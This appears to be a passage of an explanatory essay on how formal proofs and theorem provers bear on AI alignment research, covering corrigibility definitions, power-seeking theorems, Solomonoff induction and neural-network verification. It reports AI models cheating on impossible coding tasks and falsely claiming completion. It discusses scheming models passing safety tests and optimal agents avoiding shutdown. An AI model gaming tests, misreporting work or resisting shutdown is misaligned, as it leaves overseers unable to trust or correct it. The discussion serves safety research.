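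The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the classic account of this process in *Proofs and Refutations*. A teacher and students discuss Euler's formula, in which the corners of a polyhedron minus its edges plus its faces equal 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Finding the step of the proof that fails is more instructive than protecting the formula by declaring that the hollow cube isn't a polyhedron. The proof removes one face and flattens the remaining surface onto a plane, which is impossible for the hollow cube because its surface is in two separate pieces. The failed step suggests a better definition of the solids that the theorem covers.

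Lakatos argued that mathematicians keep revising their definitions as they prove theorems. A machine that easily produces proofs and counterexamples would therefore help with definitions as well as theorems. It could also show that a list of requirements is inconsistent, or that a proposed solution trades off one requirement against another, as Soares and colleagues did by hand.

Thurston's essay contains a good exercise for such a machine. A function f has derivative d at x if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that the ratio (f(x + Δx) − f(x))/Δx is within ε of d whenever 0 < |Δx| < δ. The essay misprints the second ε as δ, so the ratio only has to be within δ of d. Under the misprinted definition, the function that is 0 everywhere has derivative 5, because its ratio is always 0, which is within 6 of 5, so δ = 6 works for every ε. If a researcher asked a prover to show that a function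 has at most one derivative at each point, the prover would probably find a counterexample like this quickly.

Provers could catch several of the faults described above in the same way. A researcher could ask for an example of a broken switch under Nayebi's first definition, and the prover could prove that none exists. It could also prove that no positive error satisfies the condition for long-run benefit. These checks take little effort, and researchers who write formal alignment papers should probably run them routinely.

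Somebody still has to know which checks to ask for. Mathematicians know that derivatives are unique, so they recognize the misprint as a mistake. Everyone agrees that a corrigible agent shouldn't leave the button out to save 0.1, but they don't agree about the agent that asks people to switch it off. The number of theorems that can be proved from a definition isn't a reliable guide either. A system that looked for the assumptions that let it prove the most would choose a contradiction such as 1 = 2.

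AI systems might propose the definitions themselves. Mathematics has some older examples. In the 1990s Simon Colton's program HR, which combined simple operations to form new concepts, came up with numbers that are divisible by how many divisors they have, such as 12, which has six. Colton called these refactorable numbers, and it later turned out that two mathematicians had already studied them in 1990. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot from its geometry. The mathematicians working with them examined which measurements the network relied on, used this to define a new quantity, the natural slope, and proved a theorem about it.

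A comparably clear case for language models is hard to find, perhaps partly because a famous conjecture is a better test than a request for a useful concept. Mathematicians also get little credit for definitions, as Bessis complains, so a good definition from an AI might attract less attention than a proof.

Some mathematicians expect people to keep this part of the work. In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, Kit Yates argues that judgement about which questions and results matter will become the scarce resource. Collas (2026) thinks that machines are good at producing theorems, proofs and refutations but play no part in the work that builds human understanding. The claim about understanding seems too strong, because the mathematicians who simplified the proof about Landau–Siegel zeros did so mostly in conversation with AI models, so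 the models were already helping people understand it.

A language model can also suggest a formal version of the five English requirements and look for cases where an agent meets it but behaves badly. This is most of what Soares and colleagues did in 2015, and there is no obvious reason current models couldn't do much of it. But the kernel can't check whether a case counts as bad behavior, and a model with the goal of avoiding correction would have a reason to leave out some of the loopholes.

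## Is there a sharp line between formal theory and conceptual work?

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls research conceptual when neither experiments nor formal methods help much to evaluate it. People can only think and argue about it, and they never get to see the answer. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate.

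Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Einstein needed deep conceptual thinking to arrive at relativity, but physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics, so it was not conceptual research by this definition. Carlsmith counts people checking mathematics in the ordinary way as a formal method, so a theorem can be formally evaluated without a proof assistant.

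Carlsmith cares about the difference because people have been much better at evaluating some kinds of research than others. Physicists and biologists have made clear progress that experts recognize, while philosophers still disagree about very old questions. He therefore worries that people will find it harder to tell whether an AI has done good conceptual work.

His line divides formal alignment theory. He lists formalizing alignment concepts as conceptual research, but a proof about a formalized concept is not conceptual, because people or machines can check it. The 2015 paper on the shutdown button by Soares and colleagues contains both kinds of work. The claim that its five requirements capture what we want from a correctable agent is conceptual, but the derivation that the agent leaves the button out of its successor can be checked.

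Conceptual work can also become formal theory. Carlsmith counts research as conceptual if people would have to decide whether to rely on it before it could be tested. His examples include the 2018 paper that proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. Even that paper contained a theorem about which questions an ideal debate could settle, and a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Five years later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had a much more detailed theorem and a version of it in Lean.

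### Two numbers for one process

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. The commenter had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, take to be reabsorbed after release. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The commenter thinks the lower figure comes from measuring how fast the chemical leaves the gap between two cells and assuming that it is all reabsorbed, when most of it drifts away.

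The comment describes a hypothetical researcher, Emma, who accepts only experiments and proofs. She repeats both measurements and gets the same two numbers. It doesn't occur to her that one experiment is measuring something else, so she concludes that biology is messy and that results depend on the method.

Emma would have the same trouble with the theorem on utility indifference and the result in which an agent builds an arm to press its own shutdown button. Both results are correct, and to reconcile them she has to notice that the theorem describes manipulation too narrowly.

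Carlsmith agreed about the thinking but replied that his category concerns evaluation. If an AI suggested that the 1-millisecond figure measures drift, researchers could probably test the suggestion, for example by blocking reabsorption with a drug and seeing whether the figure changes. He also expects companies that want to automate biology to put a lot of effort into making AI good at this sort of thinking.

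The reader was not satisfied. If someone asks an AI whether a paper is missing a key idea and the AI names one, people can usually check whether that idea matters. But if the AI answers that the paper looks good, they have no way to check that nothing is missing. The reader says language models already give this kind of false reassurance. Kang and Kim pointed out that passing tests leaves the same doubt about whether a program is safe.

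Carlsmith answered that research on making AI more capable has the same problem. A model asked for a better network design might also miss the best one. So unless the AI is deliberately withholding ideas, the problem gives no special reason to think alignment is harder to automate. The reader roughly agreed.

Carlsmith's definition still holds, since it sorts claims by how people can check them and the reader gave no example of a claim it sorts wrongly. But the reader is right that research doesn't divide this way. A team can't give a machine everything checkable and treat the rest as a separate job, because somebody has to decide what to check and what the result means. The comparison with capabilities research is also not very reassuring, because a company that misses a flaw in a safety argument may release a dangerous system, whereas missing a good network design only slows its progress.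 Carlsmith acknowledges that mistakes in other fields may matter less.

Emma's two problems also differ in how she can check an answer. In the neuroscience case she can use the drug, and the result will convince people who never shared the reader's hunch. No such experiment can show whether building the arm counts as manipulation, so she can only describe the case and ask people what they think.

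A second commenter suggested dropping the categories and talking only about how hard a claim is to verify. The commenter argued that in science, people with good judgement often see the answer early from hints, then collect more direct evidence until everyone else has to accept it, whereas philosophers can't settle arguments this way, so bad ideas survive. Carlsmith was happy to talk about difficulty of verification, but thinks it is important to say what makes verification easy, and counts experiments and formal methods as two of the main things that do.

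### Neither mathematics nor science

Agent foundations, the branch of alignment theory that asks what an agent is, doesn't fit neatly into either formal theory or conceptual work. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes it as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Mathematicians may study axioms that describe nothing real, while scientists look for theories that explain what they observe. Altair wants to understand something real but works almost entirely with mathematics, and isn't yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones.

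He finds it hard to see how experiments would help, because the powerful agents he is concerned about don't exist, and building one to study it would be too dangerous. He also thinks researchers already have the information they need, such as the mathematics of computation and the workings of learning algorithms, but don't understand it. He compares this to quantum computing, where people worked out much of the theory before anyone had built a quantum computer.

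An anonymous commenter criticized the post at length. The critic argued that for every simplified model that captures something important about a complicated system, a vast number of similar-looking models fail, and only testing them against reality shows which ones work. People remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. The critic added that researchers can already study people and current AI models, which are at least somewhat like agents, and that experiments are needed to find out how far they behave like agents. The critic also suspects that computation was unusually easy to formalize, so success there is little evidence about whether agency can be formalized.

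Another commenter, aysja, defended the approach by listing ideas that came largely from thinking, including Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity. The commenter added that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic replied that these ideas succeeded only because scientists later tested and corrected them and threw out the bad ones.

Altair then moderated his position, saying that he had not meant to rule out all contact with reality and that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match it. After more than three years, he doesn't yet have a theory that makes strong claims, so he has nothing to test. When he has one, he wants it to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

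This is a reasonable answer, but it means that for several years Altair must rely almost entirely on his own and his colleagues' judgement to notice if he is on the wrong track. By Carlsmith's test, his search for the right objects is conceptual research, but his theorems about them will not be, and it should be possible to test the finished theory experimentally.

The comments contain a small example of that last stage. Cole Wyeth had predicted that language models, without extra training, would do fairly well at predicting data from the distribution that Solomonoff's ideal learner uses. Wyeth reports that they apparently do, but calls the evidence very loose. The result also doesn't show whether Solomonoff's definitions are useful for safety.

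Altair's other example was Alan Turing. He wrote that Turing worked out the theory of computation to build better computers. Two commenters doubted this. One recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and Altair conceded that he wasn't very confident. The commenters are right about the history. Hilbert had asked for a mechanical procedure that decides which statements of logic are provable, and Turing showed in 1936 that there isn't one.

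Turing's paper is still a good example, because he first had to say what a mechanical procedure is. No theorem can show that a definition matches this informal idea, and Turing argued for his by considering what a person can do with pencil and paper. But mathematicians also proved that his definition covers exactly the same functions as quite different ones that Alonzo Church and others had proposed, which is a large part of why people trust it. These proofs don't settle whether the definition is adequate, but they help a great deal. Carlsmith's test is whether formal methods help much, so Turing's definition falls on the same side as relativity, unlike a definition of agency supported only by its author's intuition.

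### Errors that nobody notices

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute sort tasks rather than whole pieces of research. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, as proving a mathematical result does, and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree about how well someone has done it. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, although they would struggle to write down the rule they use. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong.

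Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research used to decide whether the next generation is safe. They think that even if the agents are not secretly working against people, this research could add up to a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

One reason is how developers train the agents. If people reward research that looks correct to them, an agent learns to avoid only the mistakes they catch, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. Some may also be mistakes that people rarely make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For instance, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which lets the model taking the test recognize it.

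Agents can also make the same mistakes as each other. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, and agents that learned from the same reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers have biases in common too. The agents' papers may rest on the same assumption. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

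Suppose, as a made-up example, that a scheming model has a 30% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it has about a six in a million chance of passing all ten. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a scheming model would then pass every test, its chance of passing all ten is at least 10%. Even if the uncertainty stated in each paper were correct, a safety assessment that assumed independence would understate the risk by a factor of more than ten thousand.

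In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in an aether that carried light waves, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on later correction, because they may discover the error only after somebody has deployed a dangerous system.

The argument is persuasive as a warning, but nobody has measured how large the effect is. As evidence that current models produce misleading work, Bowkis and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. People caught these cases, so the figures don't measure how many errors go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues propose a better experiment, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research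 papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

Proof assistants remove one source of such errors, since a sound kernel rejects a false proof however persuasive it is. But if developers reward a model for definitions that reviewers like, the model will be under the same pressure to make its definitions persuasive. Theorems also share definitions, much as the ten papers share a theory, so a thousand checked theorems about a faulty definition of deception could all be correct and still mislead people in the same way.

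Crisp tasks can also have fuzzy parts. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent testing models for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for and how to interpret what a model did. Breaking a hard question into smaller ones, as in debate, may help if the smaller ones are easier to answer. But some of them will still require judgement, and someone has to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

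### Gödel's argument for the existence of God

Philosophy is one of Carlsmith's main examples of conceptual research, so a philosophical argument that people have given to theorem provers is a good test of his line. In 1970 Kurt Gödel showed colleagues an argument for the existence of God. It uses the idea of a "positive" property, which he characterizes mainly through axioms. In slightly simplified form, they are:

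1. For every property, either it or its opposite is positive, but not both.
2. Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive too.
3. Being godlike, which means having every positive property, is positive.
4. A positive property is necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The first two axioms imply that something could have any given positive property. An impossible property implies every property, including its own opposite, so if it were positive, its opposite would be too, which the axioms rule out. A godlike being is therefore possible. The fifth axiom implies that such a being would exist necessarily. In S5, the modal logic usually used for this argument, if it is possible that something exists necessarily, then it does exist.

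In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave Gödel's ontological argument to automated provers. One of them, Leo-II, found that his original axioms and definitions contradict each other, which nobody had noticed in about 40 years.

The contradiction comes from Gödel's definition of necessary existence. He calls a property an essence of x if it necessarily implies every property that x has. Then x exists necessarily if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it. But the definition of essence doesn't require x to have the property itself. Being different from oneself is impossible, so it implies every property and counts as an essence of everything. Since nothing could have this essence, nothing could exist necessarily. Yet Gödel's axioms imply that necessary existence is a positive property and that, for every positive property, something could have it.

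The proof of the contradiction is short in Lean. Here a property specifies which beings have it in which possible worlds. `possible` is the result that every positive property has an instance in some world. `necExists` is the fifth axiom, with Gödel's definition of essence written out.

```lean
theorem goedel_contradiction (World Being : Type)
    (Positive : (Being → World → Prop) → Prop)
    (possible : ∀ p, Positive p → ∃ w x, p x w)
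    (necExists : Positive (fun x w => ∀ p : Being → World → Prop,
      (∀ q : Being → World → Prop, q x w → ∀ v y, p y v → q y v) →
      ∀ v, ∃ y, p y v)) :
    False :=
  match possible _ necExists with
  | ⟨w, _, h⟩ =>
    match h (fun _ _ => False) (fun _ _ _ _ no => False.elim no) w with
    | ⟨_, no⟩ => no
```

The proof takes a being that exists necessarily and applies the definition to `fun _ _ => False`, the property that nothing has in any world.

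Leo-II's own refutation was less clear than this. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo found it hard to understand, and had to rebuild it in the proof assistant Isabelle before they could extract a short informal argument. Like Emma, they had a correct result whose meaning they still had to work out.

They also had to decide how much the contradiction mattered. The logician Dana Scott had written a version of the argument that avoids it by adding a small condition, that x must have its own essence. Gödel presumably left this condition out by mistake. If so, the prover refuted what he wrote but not the argument he had in mind.

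Software also confirmed that Scott's axioms are consistent. For example, all five hold in a single possible world that contains one object, if the positive properties are the ones that object has. The object could be anything, even a pebble. The consistency proof shows that the axioms can be true together, but it doesn't show that they are true of God.

Provers have also helped show which assumptions an argument needs. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo found that a weaker logic than S5 is enough for Scott's version, so critics can't defeat the argument just by rejecting S5. In 2011 Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta had studied Anselm's much older argument for God's existence, using three premises. The prover Prover9 derived the conclusion from only one of them. Critics could then see which premise to attack, though the argument was no more convincing than before.

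Scott's axioms imply that everything true is necessarily true, which Jordan Howard Sobel found by hand in 1987 and the provers confirmed. If it rained in Vienna this morning, for example, the godlike being has the property of existing in a world where it did. Since being godlike is its essence, this property follows necessarily from being godlike. A godlike being exists necessarily, so the rain was necessary.

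Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject or change the axioms. A follower of Spinoza, who thought that everything happens necessarily, might accept the conclusion instead. Both sides can use a prover to work out what they are committed to, and to check whether revised axioms still prove that God exists without this consequence. They can't use it to settle whether necessary existence is a positive property, or whether "positive" means anything definite.

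### Kind, degree or stage?

Single, fully stated claims do differ in kind. A proof can settle "These axioms are consistent" because it is a claim about what follows from the axioms. "Necessary existence is positive" is itself an axiom, so the question is whether it is true, and a prover can derive it only from other premises that people may doubt. A more powerful prover would settle more claims of the first kind but none of the second.

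Formal work helps people judge some concepts more than others. It helped a lot with Turing's definition, because several independent definitions proved equivalent. It helped somewhat with Gödel's axioms, by showing people what they would have to accept. With corrigibility, formal results have so far been better at exposing bad definitions than at supporting a good one.

In a research project, formal and conceptual work are mostly stages that people repeat. Gödel chose axioms, Scott repaired a definition, Sobel derived a strange consequence, and other philosophers then changed the axioms. Researchers applied provers to this work late, though provers could have done the formal steps much sooner. Alignment theorists could use provers for the formal steps from the start. Each time a prover found a strange consequence, they would still have to decide whether to change the definition or accept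 the consequence, and with faster proofs they would face that decision more often.

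## What do theorems about idealized agents say about trained neural networks?

Theorems in alignment theory usually concern an idealized agent, a mathematically defined decision-maker such as a perfect optimizer. AI companies instead adjust billions of numbers, called weights, in a neural network until its outputs score well in training, and nobody chooses the decision procedure that results. The best-known theorems affected by this difference are about whether AI systems will seek power.

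### Why an optimal agent avoids shutdown

Having money and staying switched on both help with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this observation in theorems about Markov decision processes. In these, an agent moves between a finite number of states, its actions determine the probability of each move, and each state carries a reward. A policy specifies an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

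Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to one end state, in which the agent is off. Right leads to a junction from which it can reach any of three end states, in which it keeps running. The agent stays in its end state forever and maximizes its long-run average reward, so only the end state's reward matters. If each end state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so there is a 3/4 probability that the optimal policy goes right. With 99 end states on the right, the probability would be 99/100.

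Turner and colleagues' theorems hold without independent random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on shutdown in 6 of these, and going right is optimal in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call such a set of rearrangements an orbit. They say optimal policies "tend to" prefer one option to another if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favor the first option as the second.

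"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that agents maximizing average reward tend not to end up stuck in any given state. Shutdown is such a state in many environments. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost stays on the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Survival is therefore optimal for most reward functions, although most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

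The paper defines power separately, as roughly how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. More power is not always better for the agent. In one example, an action that leads towards three end states gives more power than a shortcut to two of them, but the shortcut is optimal with probability 2/3.

### Does a trained network fit the theorem?

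The small case describes a trained network only if the network pursues reward, it acts optimally, and every assignment of rewards to states is equally plausible.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks are rarely optimal in complicated environments. If an agent in the small case never discovers two of the three end states on the right, its probability of going right falls from 3/4 to 1/2. An early critic told Turner that an optimal policy for anything like the real world is a cheat sheet rather than a skill, since finding it would take infinite computing power. Turner replied that it helps to understand a simplified case before adding complications. He later wrote that the critic had been right, and that not listening had made his work much less useful.

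*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the result doesn't depend on optimality. The decision procedure only needs to be retargetable, which means roughly that changing its goal can redirect it to other outcomes. In the small case, an agent that wants the *lowest* reward also goes right with probability 3/4, and so does one that picks the better of two end states drawn at random from the four. These agents share little except that swapping the rewards of two end states also swaps how the agent treats them. An agent that chooses left or right by coin toss lacks this property and goes right only half the time.

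The assumption about rewards is harder to remove. Designers don't assign rewards at random, and a designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown will try to reward it for doing so. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to find a reward function without bad incentives. Thorstad (2024) replies in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that this difficulty needs its own argument. He thinks that without one, the theorems show at most that designers should exercise some judgement.

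The probability also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If we count "off in the kitchen", "off in the hall" and "off in the garage" as three end states, three of the six end states lie on each side, and the probability of going right is 1/2. The robot hasn't changed, so the figure of 3/4 came partly from how we described the states.

Turner now thinks the worst problem is the assumption that a trained network pursues reward. Reinforcement learning only makes a network more likely to repeat whatever it did before a high reward. A network rewarded for each chess game it wins may acquire many habits that win games without having any goal about the reward itself. Turner writes in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that he "misdirected thousands of hours" into proving power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers.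 He has a better opinion of the 2022 paper, which he thinks might apply to realistic agents.

Some readers thought he had overcorrected. One commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* pointed out that some systems do maximize reward directly, including programs that search through possible future moves before they act. Another argued that if perfect training would produce an unaligned AI, imperfect training is very unlikely to produce one that is both aligned and highly capable.

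The rocket argument is a good reply to the claim that a system is safe merely because it isn't optimal, but it doesn't justify the 3/4 figure. A theorem about optimal agents can be a reason for designers to worry even if it doesn't show how often a trained network will resist shutdown.

### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training in the theorem. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behavior in training is optimal. In the computer game CoinRun, for example, every training level had a coin at the end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

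Suppose the agent is now in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can never return to a state it saw in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of these new states, so we can rearrange them and still have a training-compatible goal. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting makes carrying on optimal, provided the agent is patient enough. With n such states there are n different swaps, so each goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that favor carrying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favor carrying on, which is 3/4 again when n is 3.

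This is an improvement because only the rewards in unfamiliar states are now arbitrary. But Krakovna and Kramár still assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible goals, and that the agent pursues it optimally. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad criticized the assumption that the choice is random.

They also assume that no reward is negative, and the theorem's conclusion depends on this. In their model the agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but it can collect other rewards repeatedly. Suppose the four rewards are −1, −2, −3 and −4, and the agent values each step 0.9 times as much as the one before. Shutdown then gives a total of at least −4, while carrying on gives at most −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − ... = −10. Shutdown is therefore optimal in all 24 arrangements of the rewards, the reverse of the theorem's conclusion. Nobody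 knows whether the goals of a trained network, if it has any, are more like rewards or penalties.

Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of taking over the world. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI will disempower humanity would have to show that it wants power enough to override everything else it cares about. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic and finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. It adds that the idea predicts nothing in the many situations where no option clearly gives more power than the others. According to the paper, the idea will probably predict more when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which is the situation people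 worry about most.

### Language models and the ideal predictor

The case for applying idealized theory to real networks is stronger for prediction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the standard definition of Solomonoff's ideal learner, in which the possible processes are computer programs. The weight of a string x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

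and the probability that the next bit is b is M(xb)/M(x), where xb is x followed by b. A program that is 10 bits longer gets 1,024 times less weight. This leads to a remarkable guarantee. If a program of k bits describes the process that generates the data, the learner's total loss is at most about k bits more than that of someone who knew the process from the start, however long the sequence is.

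No computer can run this learner, but training might produce something similar. Developers train a language model to give high probability to whatever comes next. If the training data came from randomly chosen programs, Solomonoff's predictions would get the best possible average score, so a network that scored almost as well would have to make similar predictions. This argument holds whatever happens inside the network, even if it has no goals. In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesize that transformers, the networks behind most language models, approximate Solomonoff's method better than any other existing predictor.

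In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passed random characters through neural networks with random weights, which turned the noise into partly predictable text, and fed some of the output through further random networks. He then trained transformers on about 20 million of these sequences, each 512 characters long, and on no human writing.

Bloem tested the transformers, without further training, on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code. Pure guessing takes 8 bits per character. The transformers did much better, and also beat a Markov model that predicts each character from at most the five before it, using counts from the same passage. Larger transformers did better on this real-world data. When Bloem trained one further on Wikipedia or on the source code of Linux, it reached about the same performance as a transformer that started from random weights,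 but about a million sequences sooner. This reduces total training only if many tasks reuse the same transformer, because its initial training took 20 million synthetic sequences.

The transformers did worse on simple artificial data, and the Markov model outperformed them on most of it. One test repeatedly shows six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse. A very short program can predict every reversed bit, but the transformers didn't solve the task. Bloem says a truly universal model should have no trouble with it, and he calls the word "universal" a slight overstatement for his method. He proved that repeated random computation can imitate a universal computer running for any fixed number of steps, but the guaranteed weight on its outputs shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so the theorem guarantees little about patterns that take a long computation to produce.

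*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) presents the opposing view. A compressor of the kind Claude Shannon studied uses how often patterns occur, while Solomonoff's learner looks for programs that generate the data. The difference matters for a sequence such as 123124125126, which a program can generate by counting upwards but which is hard to predict from local frequencies. Bloem tested his transformers on this kind of sequence, and they beat the Markov model only slightly. His results therefore show that general patterns from random computation carry over to human text, but are weak evidence that a network finds the underlying program.

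AIXI Labs, a new AI safety organization, wants to apply the idealized theory to action as well as prediction by studying Hutter's agent AIXI. Its founders believe that agents which keep learning from reward over long periods will converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, though they admit that this claim needs to be made more rigorous. They plan to study safety measures for variants of AIXI, adapt the promising ones to agents built on language models, and test them. *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of essays with a similar outlook, proposes that researchers turn the usual informal complaints about AIXI into precise results within the theory.

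The founders have a good reason not to use simpler models. Textbook theorems about reinforcement learning often assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. But an agent that could cause a catastrophe has to learn to avoid some mistakes without ever making them. The theory of AIXI can at least describe this problem.

One critic objects that AIXI solves the wrong problem. AIXI takes its reward as given and maximizes it, tampering with the source if necessary. Developers use reward to signal the behavior they want, and they will keep choosing training methods that convey that signal. At present they train a model on human text, then reward it on short tasks, where people can judge the results fairly easily. If developers move to longer tasks only when reward still conveys what they want, their systems may never resemble AIXI.

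The evidence about prediction can't settle whether theorems about AIXI apply to trained networks, because a network could match the predictions of Solomonoff's learner perfectly without pursuing reward. AIXI Labs therefore needs to test its ideas on real agents, as it plans to. If a safety measure works for AIXI but fails on a language model, the group will have learned something about how the two differ.

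### Proofs about the weights

Researchers can also prove theorems about an actual network instead of an idealized agent. A trained network is a long formula with known numbers, so claims about its outputs are as precise as claims in arithmetic.

The most developed method is robustness verification, which proves that small changes to an input cannot change the answer. Here is a toy example with two neurons. Let x be the number of steps by which somebody brightens a pixel, with a negative number for darkening. One neuron outputs x + 20 and the other x + 10, except that each outputs 0 if its sum is negative. The network says "cat" if the first output minus the second is positive. Lean can prove that no change of up to 10 steps alters this answer:

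```lean
theorem still_a_cat (x : Int) (lo : -10 ≤ x) (hi : x ≤ 10) :
    0 < max 0 (x + 20) - max 0 (x + 10) := by
  omega
```

A fast way to check larger networks is to track only the range of each neuron. Here the first neuron lies between 10 and 30 and the second between 0 and 20, so this method shows only that their difference lies between −10 and 30. The difference is in fact always 10, but the method can't rule out a wrong answer because it ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. An exact method can check each combination of positive and negative neuron sums separately, but 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

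Practical tools mix the two methods and rule out most combinations early. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. By the early 2020s, tools could verify some image classifiers with millions of weights, but the language model GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

The property is also narrow. A proof that slightly brightening a photograph won't change the label doesn't show that the label was right. Defining a "small change" is harder still for a request in English, since adding the word "not" can reverse its meaning.

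### Explanations shorten proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on how often a network gets the right answer, which is closer to what users care about. Gross and colleagues trained very small transformers to find the largest number in a short list. They then based their proofs on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights how it computes its outputs.

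The obvious proof is to run the network on every possible list. If there are 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of four and about 10¹⁸ lists of ten. We can write a shorter proof if we notice that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. In a simplified network of this kind, the attention a number receives depends on a score for that number and the last one in the list, so a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores covers lists of any length. A second table of the same size records how strongly each number in a list favors each possible answer. We can then base the proof on these two tables and assume the worst case for anything they don't determine.

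*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation of how the network works, and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. A faithful explanation makes the guarantee stronger and the proof shorter. Gross and colleagues could therefore grade their own explanations by the strength of the guarantee. Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025 continued this line of work.

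The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. No explanation covers every detail of the weights, and the remainder looks like noise. Suppose the right answer leads by a margin of 5, and 10,000 unexplained effects each add or subtract 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they will typically add up to about 1, too little to change the answer. But someone writing a proof can't assume that the signs are unrelated. They can add up all 10,000 effects, which makes the proof long, or allow for the worst case, a total of 100, which makes the guarantee worthless. In a deep network, the looseness of the bounds also multiplies across layers, so if three layers each make the bound 100 times too loose, the final bound is a million times too loose.

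Proof length grows with unexplained structure because a single general argument can cover all the weights that follow a known pattern, while the rest need checking one by one. Gross and colleagues met this problem in single-layer networks with no ordinary neurons between the attention step and the output. They could only slightly shorten the part of the proof about what the network copies, and they left larger models to future work.

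### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, has proposed giving up certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from mathematicians' common habit of treating two things as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

Prime numbers show how this works. Near one million, about 1 number in 14 is prime. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime for about 1 in 190 values of n. But if n is an odd prime, then n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about 1 in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 1 in 127, and similar corrections for larger primes bring it close to 1 in 145. Each argument revises the estimate, but none of them is a proof.

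For the network with 10,000 unexplained effects, the same reasoning gives less than a one-in-a-million chance that they overturn the right answer. This estimate stands until someone shows that the effects are related. It is based on the weights rather than on running the network on examples, so in principle it could reveal a failure that occurs on one in a trillion inputs, which a million tests would almost certainly miss.

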